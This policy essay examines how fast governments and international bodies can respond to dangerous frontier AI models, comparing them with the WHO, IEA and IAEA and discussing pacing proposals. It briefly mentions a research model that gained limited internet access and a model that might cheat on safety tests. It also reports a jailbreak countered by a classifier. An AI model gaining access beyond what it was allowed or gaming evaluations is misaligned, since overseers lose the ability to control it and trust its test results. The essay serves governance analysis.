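The government also explained very little. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials gave no details of the threat in the 1 p.m. call, and the letter that evening did not describe the concern either. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It is hard for a company to fix a fault quickly without knowing what it is. Officials might answer that they had spent the morning explaining the danger and that Anthropic did not want to hear it. A short written description would have avoided this dispute.

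The government acted in one day and took 18 days to reverse its decision. During that time Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and CAISI tested it before Anthropic deployed it. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. The classifier therefore seems to have done little to keep this particular ability from attackers, though it may stop people from using similar prompts to reach more dangerous abilities.

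Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision publicly on X, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement to release the models with new guardrails. Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* reports that Lutnick also said his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" is surprising because the president had expressly declined to create mandatory licensing in his order of 2 June. One person told Axios that the country now had a "de-facto licensing regime". Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

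Stopping a model before checking the evidence can be sensible when the danger may grow by the hour. It is easier to defend if the check is quick and the developer knows what it has to prove. Neither was true in June, and customers around the world lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

The order formally targeted foreigners, and some of them waited longest for access. Anthropic was already blocking users in hostile countries, so the order's main new effect was on allies and on foreigners living in the United States. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners, although Mythos 5 was the version intended for defending software.

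Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If developers build such controls, the next directive could cut off everyone except Americans. That would cause less anger in the United States, so officials might be more willing to issue it.

### The "trusted partners" scheme

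The G7 summit opened in Évian three days after the order. Other governments, already worried about what Mythos could do to their banks, now also had to worry about losing American models overnight. Macron argued that Europe needed tools like Mythos to protect its energy, water and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the leaders that safe access to the best models was in their "mutual interest", as The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports.

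Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported on 16 June, in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, that G7 leaders were discussing a scheme to give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models. Al Majalla describes this as a compromise between American restrictions and European demands. At lunch the next day, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported this, but the lunch produced no binding outcome, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

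Besides being fairer, giving allies access would let them check a developer's findings themselves. If British or Japanese testers already had a model when its developer reported a dangerous capability, they could do this within days, and their governments would not have to take an American agency's word for it. But under the scheme the United States would still decide who counts as trusted, and it could presumably withdraw access as quickly as it did in June.

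Macron told reporters that the leaders had agreed to build a "platform for discussion and cooperation" among democracies, with common standards and shared information about security. Ministers were to finalise the design in September, about three months after the summit, which would have been faster than the G7's Hiroshima code.

In mid-July, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) still described the "trusted partner" programme as a reported initiative. Macron had said he expected progress on access within weeks. The other G7 members were also looking for ways to depend less on the United States. The working session included the heads of leading AI companies from every G7 country, which Bitter reads as a sign that these governments want their own capabilities.

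Evidence of what happened to the scheme in the autumn is indirect. Journalists could not establish whether the White House's testing framework allowed foreign governments to be trusted partners, and Britain's AISI had no chance to test Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September. AISI would probably have been among the first to benefit if the summit had produced a working arrangement by then. On 6 October Anthropic opened a new version of its own programme, in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access. Governments may have made unreported private arrangements, but the publicly known access in October required applying to Anthropic under rules the company had written, which an American export order could still override.

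### If the developer had been someone else

Both episodes involved closed models from one American company, and they are not fully independent. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, so Fable 5 was under suspicion partly because of what had happened in April. Anthropic was also fighting the government in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. People familiar with the bank meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed the concern was about the financial system and unrelated to that dispute. The dispute may still have made both sides less patient in June.

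In April Anthropic announced the danger itself and kept the model off the market, which made it easier for other governments to respond. The G7 never had to decide whether to ask for a delay, which would have been much harder than endorsing a study of cyber risks. If a developer had kept quiet and launched on schedule, ministers would have had less information and would have needed to act before the release date. A biological danger would also have involved health and security ministries, which meet on other dates, and the finance officials who reacted quickly to Mythos might have had little to contribute.

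The June order worked because Anthropic was within reach of American law and could switch its model off. Z.ai was outside the reach of American law, and it could not switch GLM-5.3 off after publishing the weights.

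## Ways to speed up decisions or slow down releases

International bodies in other fields have acted within days, mostly because their members settled the difficult questions before the emergency. Governments could copy some of these procedures for AI. AI companies could also allow more time for decisions by delaying the release of a new model. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require them to wait.

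### Disease outbreaks

Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, which bind nearly every country, a government must assess reports of an urgent outbreak within 48 hours. Officials consider whether the effect on health is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the outbreak may be an international emergency, and the government has 24 hours after the assessment to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO can also ask a government about an outbreak it has heard about from other sources, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply.

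WHO's director-general decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The director-general has to consult a committee of experts but can act without its agreement, and the member states don't vote. In July 2022, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared mpox an emergency although his committee had not reached a consensus.

WHO has responded at very different speeds under the same rules. It declared an emergency over swine flu in April 2009, seven days after the United States reported its first cases, but took 138 days to declare one over Ebola in West Africa in 2014. The Associated Press later reported, based on internal documents, that WHO officials had worried about angering the affected countries and hurting their economies.

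WHO took 30 days to declare Covid-19 an international emergency. On 31 December 2019, its office in China noticed a public statement about pneumonia cases in Wuhan. WHO asked the government for information the next day and received it on 3 January. The expert committee met on 22 and 23 January and was divided, partly because the regulations offered no intermediate level of alarm. Tedros declared the emergency on 30 January. The recommendations he issued with it were not binding, and many governments did little for weeks. The independent panel that later reviewed the response called February 2020 "a lost month".

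### Oil shortages

Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo. Members must keep stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and the founding treaty sets a timetable for using them. If the agency's staff find that members have lost 7% of their oil supply, or soon will, a committee meets within 48 hours to check the figures. It has another 48 hours to report, and the governing board then has 48 hours to meet. Unless the board votes by a special majority within two more days to change or cancel the emergency measures, members must carry them out within the next 15 days. The whole process takes at most 23 days.

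The best part of this design is that the measures go ahead unless members vote to stop them. One reluctant government can delay a response in a body that needs consensus, but under the IEA treaty it would have to persuade most of the others to vote against the measures.

IEA members have often used a looser procedure that doesn't require a 7% shortfall. They agreed to release oil four days after Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005 and five days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2011 they took about four months to respond to the loss of Libyan oil, since nothing obliged them to decide sooner. Their quickest release was in January 1991. The board approved a plan on the 11th, when war with Iraq looked likely, and put it into effect on the 17th, the day the bombing began.

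### Nuclear accidents

The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, 153 days after the explosion, and it entered into force a month later. It requires a country to notify others "forthwith" of an accident that could send dangerous amounts of radioactive material across a border, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) passes the information on. The convention speeds up notice but doesn't provide for a joint decision, so each government decides for itself how to respond.

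The IAEA's members adopted this binding treaty in nine fewer days than the G7 took to write its voluntary code for AI developers. It helped that fallout had just frightened millions of people, and that the negotiators could start from voluntary guidelines the IAEA had published on the same subject in 1985. They drafted the convention in about four weeks.

### Which features save time

| Body | How it learns of an emergency | What triggers action | Who decides | Days to a decision |
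| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WHO | Governments must report within 24 hours | An official's judgement | Director-general | 7, 30 and 138 |
| IEA | Staff already collect members' oil data | A 7% shortfall, or the board's judgement | Governing board | 4, 5 and about 120 |
| IAEA | Governments must report at once | A release that may cross a border | Each government | No joint decision |

A standing mandate saves the most time because nobody has to negotiate who may act. The UN General Assembly spent 221 days on that kind of question when it set up its AI panel. Permanent technical staff help with verification, as at the IEA, which can confirm a shortage quickly because it routinely collects oil figures.

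Delegating the decision to one official is less reliable. Under this arrangement, WHO acted in a week in 2009 but took almost five months in 2014. The official may hesitate, especially when a declaration would harm the country that reported the problem. A numerical trigger leaves less room for hesitation, though members can avoid it by choosing another procedure, as IEA members did.

A duty to notify works best when the event is hard to hide. Wuhan's health authorities had published their statement before WHO asked about it, and Swedish instruments detected the fallout from Chernobyl. No instrument in a neighbouring country can detect a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, so other governments may have no reason to ask if the company keeps quiet. An AI version of the 24-hour rule would therefore need inspectors or whistleblowers inside the company.

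### Thresholds and contingency plans

Governments have already tried to agree on a trigger for AI. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, hoping to have proposals ready for the Paris summit nine months later. The Paris statement contained no thresholds. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's AI panel, presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. Its signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never be allowed to do.

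Agreeing on a threshold in advance shortens only the decision step, and only if governments have also agreed what to do when a model crosses it. If they had chosen "can break into a fully updated web browser without human help" as the threshold, and had agreed to respond by asking for a delay and warning software makers, they would have had nothing left to negotiate when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. They would still have had to learn that the model had crossed the threshold and confirm it.

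A more complete proposal came from a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, who met in Venice in September 2024. They wanted national safety authorities to agree on how to prepare for emergencies, with model registration, incident reports, tripwires and contingency plans. Registration and incident reports would help with notice, tripwires with the decision, and contingency plans with implementation. Verification is the weak point, because the scientists expected much of the necessary technology to come from future research. The proposal also depends on every major country having an authority with enough staff and legal power.

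### A line between Washington and Beijing

A hotline is the proposal that has progressed furthest. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the American and Chinese governments agreed during President Xi's state visit in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks in November. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence".

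Before travelling to China in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing test methods and that each side could alert the other directly to a serious incident, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But as of 17 November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

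Like the older hotlines, the channel would speed up notice but not decision or implementation. Shared test methods could later speed up verification, because each side would understand what the other had measured. The agreement's wording also leaves a gap, because both statements refer to "incidents" and a worrying laboratory test result may not count as one. The nuclear convention covers releases that are "likely" as well as those that have happened. Adding a similar phrase would require little of the two governments.

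### Notices between institutes and joint exercises

The network of government AI institutes could warn its members without waiting for ministers. Ten governments and the European Union agreed at the Seoul summit to create the network, and the British government said then that the institutes would share information about models' capabilities and risks and monitor safety incidents. The agreement set no deadline for sharing information. A rule copied from the International Health Regulations could require an institute to tell the others within 24 hours of confirming a dangerous capability.

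This would speed up notice, and verification too if members trusted each other's tests. The institutes could probably agree on it without a treaty. The main obstacle is the non-disclosure agreements they sign to get access to models. Companies would have to agree in advance to allow urgent notices, and some would refuse if the network included a government they distrusted.

Participants in the discussions behind the ITU's report wanted worldwide horizon scanning and shared early warning systems. These could help governments prepare for capabilities that are a year away, but warnings about a specific unreleased model would depend on the information companies share.

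Emergency procedures also need practice. On 18 May 2026 the G7's Cyber Expert Group, which includes finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors, finished an exercise simulating a large cyberattack on all seven countries at once, according to its *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). The group ran an earlier exercise in 2024 and plans to hold them more often.

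The exercise tested how officials communicate and recover once an attack is under way, which is mostly implementation. The group could add a scenario in which a developer reports that an unreleased model can break into payment systems. Officials would find out whom to call, what evidence they would want and whether they may share it. This addition is realistic because the United States will take over the G7 presidency in January 2027, and the Treasury has said it wants more practical cooperation through this group. The exercise would not include the health and security ministries that a finding about biological risks would concern.

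### False alarms

A low threshold for raising the alarm would catch more dangerous models but also produce many false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose 50 of every 1,000 tested models have a dangerous new capability, and a test detects 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false even though the test is fairly good.

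If a second institute with an equally good test must confirm each result, about 40 correct alarms and 10 false ones remain, and the share of alarms that are false drops from 68% to 19%. The second test takes perhaps eight days, and about five more dangerous models go undetected. These figures assume that the two tests make different mistakes. If both institutes use the same benchmark, or the model cheats in the same way on both tests, the second test will add much less.

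The best approach is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A single test result could justify a confidential warning and a request to postpone a launch by two weeks, while a confirmed result could justify a longer restriction. WHO members drew a similar lesson from Covid-19 and in 2024 added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", to the International Health Regulations. A graduated system would have suited the Claude Fable 5 case, in which American officials had no agreed step short of cutting off access.

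False alarms also make people less willing to act the next time. After the 2009 swine flu proved milder than expected, European parliamentarians accused WHO of exaggerating the threat. An AI body that stopped three harmless releases would have trouble stopping a fourth, even if its tests showed that the model was dangerous.

### Why governments keep the decision to themselves

A small committee needs legitimate authority to delay a product used by hundreds of millions of people. WHO's director-general has legitimate authority to act in health emergencies because almost every government approved the regulations in advance. The director-general's recommendations also leave the final choice to governments. The AI institutes' network has only ten members and no comparable mandate.

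Governments can speed up decisions by negotiating a mandate in advance, even if that takes a long time, and then applying it quickly. A General Assembly resolution could ask the institutes to issue urgent notices and invite non-members to receive them. But the resolution would not force the United States or China to comply.

Chatham House doubts that the United States or China would agree to much. The United States can already regulate its own companies, so it gains little from letting an international body constrain them. Chatham House thinks China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training. Many smaller countries care more about getting the technology than about restricting it. Governments also need to agree on what counts as credible evidence before they can agree on when to act.

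For these reasons, Chatham House thinks that lasting governance of AI may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing would clearly cause more political damage than working together. Past cases largely support this view. Governments created the IEA after the oil embargo, adopted the nuclear convention after Chernobyl, and finished revising the health regulations two years after the SARS outbreak of 2003.

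But in two of these cases much of the work came before the crisis. The IAEA had its 1985 guidelines, and WHO's members had asked for new health regulations in 1995. A disaster can give politicians a reason to sign but leaves negotiators little time to work out definitions and triggers. Governments that expect no agreement until a crisis should therefore have a draft ready.

Some of the argument is also out of date. Chatham House writes that governments lack the legal authority to evaluate companies' models or compel disclosure, but the EU's AI Office has had both powers since August 2026. The American and Chinese governments agreed on their incident channel without a catastrophe, though within three months of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, so a frightening incident may be enough for a modest agreement.

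Relying on a crisis to make governments agree is riskier with AI than with oil. IEA members could still use their stocks after the next shortage began, but if the crisis is an attack using an open-weight model, the weights will already be on thousands of computers by the time governments agree.

### Calls to slow down

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. At that point he wanted institutions to move faster. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Over the next few months, he and others in the industry began to ask for slower AI development as well.

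On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The number of signatories later reached 1,171, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but argued that no company or country could safely do so alone and that society might need "the option to buy time".

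Others wanted companies to start without waiting for governments. In a letter dated 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the signatories called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and let third parties verify it. They presented the framework as an addition to laws and international agreements, which they thought would take too long given how quickly they expected AI to advance. Companies could then act without a government decision, but they would still have to agree among themselves, and competition law may restrict what rivals can agree.

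A week later, Amodei (2026) published his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators with the same access as employees, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He admitted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. In 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, he had thought a slowdown pointless. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

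The embedded evaluators may matter more to international bodies than the slowdown itself. They would verify safety practices, report incidents, and be inside the company when a finding is made. That makes them AI's closest equivalent to the radiation detector in Sweden. Anthropic has committed to embedding evaluators and agreed in October to let METR assess its models and practices. An evaluator's contract will determine whether it may tell a foreign government what it sees.

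### The proposed wait

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for an American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026) summarises them well in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Companies at or near the frontier would assess risks whenever they begin to train a model or use it internally. Government or licensed testers could block releases and internal training. Evaluators would work inside the companies, which could not proceed with a model whose capabilities had outgrown its safeguards.

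The most original part of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's plan is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

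The wait would not by itself delay a release. The company could continue its research with its previous model, so the wait would probably slow progress by less than its full length. It is meant to prevent a danger that begins inside the company, before any tests for a public launch could stop it. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If so, outside supervision is most valuable during the first months of a new model's internal use.

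For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Amodei called the six weeks a substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

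The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's promised 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near a cliff, and Anthropic's promise to slowing down to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. On these assumptions, the proposed law could give governments enough time to negotiate some kind of agreement, but Anthropic's voluntary wait could not.

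### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has twice paused some training for safety reasons. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says it now runs frontier training without live internet access and can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

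The implementation step can therefore be almost instant when the developer wants to stop. These pauses also show that a leading company can withstand a two-week delay. However, OpenAI chose when each pause began and ended, and both followed problems with its models' own behaviour. A company may be less willing to pause over a capability that customers would pay for, such as finding flaws in software.

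A pause of 11 or 14 days is useful to an outside body mainly because it can be extended. A company could let governments use that time by agreeing to tell the institutes when it pauses and to wait for their answer before it resumes.

### Who gains from a slowdown

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets the government to write rules in its own favour. Dave Karpf wants more regulation but is suspicious for similar reasons. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it asked everyone to slow down.

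Company proposals deserve suspicion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework that OpenAI published in June. It found that the part about overriding state laws was far more detailed than the parts about measurement, thresholds and who would do the assessing, and that most of what the system would need to work did not exist yet.

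The charge applies less well to Amodei's waiting period. A company that had just trained the best model would have to wait while competitors further behind would not, so the rule would hold back the leader most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. One would not expect a company seeking protection to take either position. Mandatory testing is more open to the charge, since a large company can afford it more easily than a new one. If all the leading companies waited together, they would also keep their positions.

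### Developers who don't wait

A voluntary wait is hard to maintain when competitors continue. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models one day before Amodei's essay appeared. A federal law would solve this problem among American companies, but Chinese companies would remain free to continue.

Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. Three 60-day waits would use up a six-month lead, again assuming that each one delays the next model by the full 60 days. A government that cares about the lead would therefore want China to impose a wait too, or some other way to slow Chinese developers. Amodei favours tighter export controls. Mowshowitz supports three bills to tighten them, and agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

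Export controls make it harder for the United States and China to agree on a joint delay, because China has little reason to help protect a lead that those controls are meant to preserve. It would also be hard to check whether a company was keeping its promise. A company can use a new model for research in an ordinary data centre without anyone outside noticing, whereas a missile test is visible from space. If China won't admit inspectors, the United States would have to rely on intelligence or trust.

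This is a strong argument against long unilateral waits repeated with every model, but a weaker one against a single wait after a dangerous finding. An American company that held back one model for 60 days would lose some ground, but the best open-weight models have usually been at least two months behind the frontier when released. The danger from a Chinese competitor also depends on its safeguards, which governments could discuss without agreeing on a wait.

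### What 30, 60 or 90 days would allow

How long governments took in earlier cases suggests what each length of wait would make possible. This estimate assumes that outside testers get the model on the first day of the wait and make a finding on day 8, other governments hear of it on day 11, and a second institute confirms it on day 19. The decision then takes as long as a comparable one did in the past. For the G7's texts on Mythos Preview and the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident, the count starts on day 11, because the measured times already include any checking.

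| Act | Days it took before | Day of adoption | Shortest of the three waits that is long enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US order to an American developer | 1 | 20 | 30 days |
| Recommendation from a UN emergency session | 6 | 25 | 30 days |
| EU AI Office measure, with two weeks for the company to respond | 14 | 33 | 60 days |
| Narrow change to an OECD text | 23 | 42 | 60 days |
| G7 finance ministers' text | 42 | 53 | 60 days |
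| G7 leaders' text | 71 | 82 | 90 days |
| UN panel's brief | 52 to 82 | 63 to 93 | 90 days, or slightly too late |
| UN General Assembly's first AI resolution | about 90 | about 109 | None |
| G7 code of conduct | 162 | 181 | None |

Anthropic's 14 days would run out before the second institute had finished its test. A 30-day wait is long enough for a national order, and for the AI Office if it treats the case as urgent and skips the company's response. Extending the wait from 30 to 60 days makes the biggest difference, because the OECD and G7 ministers would also have time to decide. Extending it from 60 to 90 days mostly adds time for statements and scientific advice. Only the American and European measures in the table bind a developer, so any other measure would still require someone to act before the wait ended.

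These dates depend on what the wait covers. Under Amodei's proposal, a company could still release the model on day 20 but would have to wait before using it to build a successor. To protect the public from misuse, lawmakers would have to apply the wait to release as well. The G7 would also take longer if it had no meeting coming up soon.

Mythos Preview provides a rough check. Anthropic began using it internally on 24 February 2026, so a 60-day wait from that date would have ended on 25 April and a 90-day wait on 25 May. The G7 finance ministers published their text on 19 May, in time for only the 90-day wait, and the leaders' statement of 17 June came after both dates. The ministers heard of the model 42 days after internal use began, nearly halfway through the 90-day wait.

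Faster procedures and longer waits would work best together. If a 24-hour rule cut notice from three days to one and governments accepted the first institute's result, the AI Office could finish its ordinary procedure on day 23 instead of day 33, within a 30-day wait. The OECD would finish on day 32, two days too late. Quicker notice would move the G7 finance ministers' text only from day 53 to day 51, because they spent most of their 42 days waiting for the next meeting.
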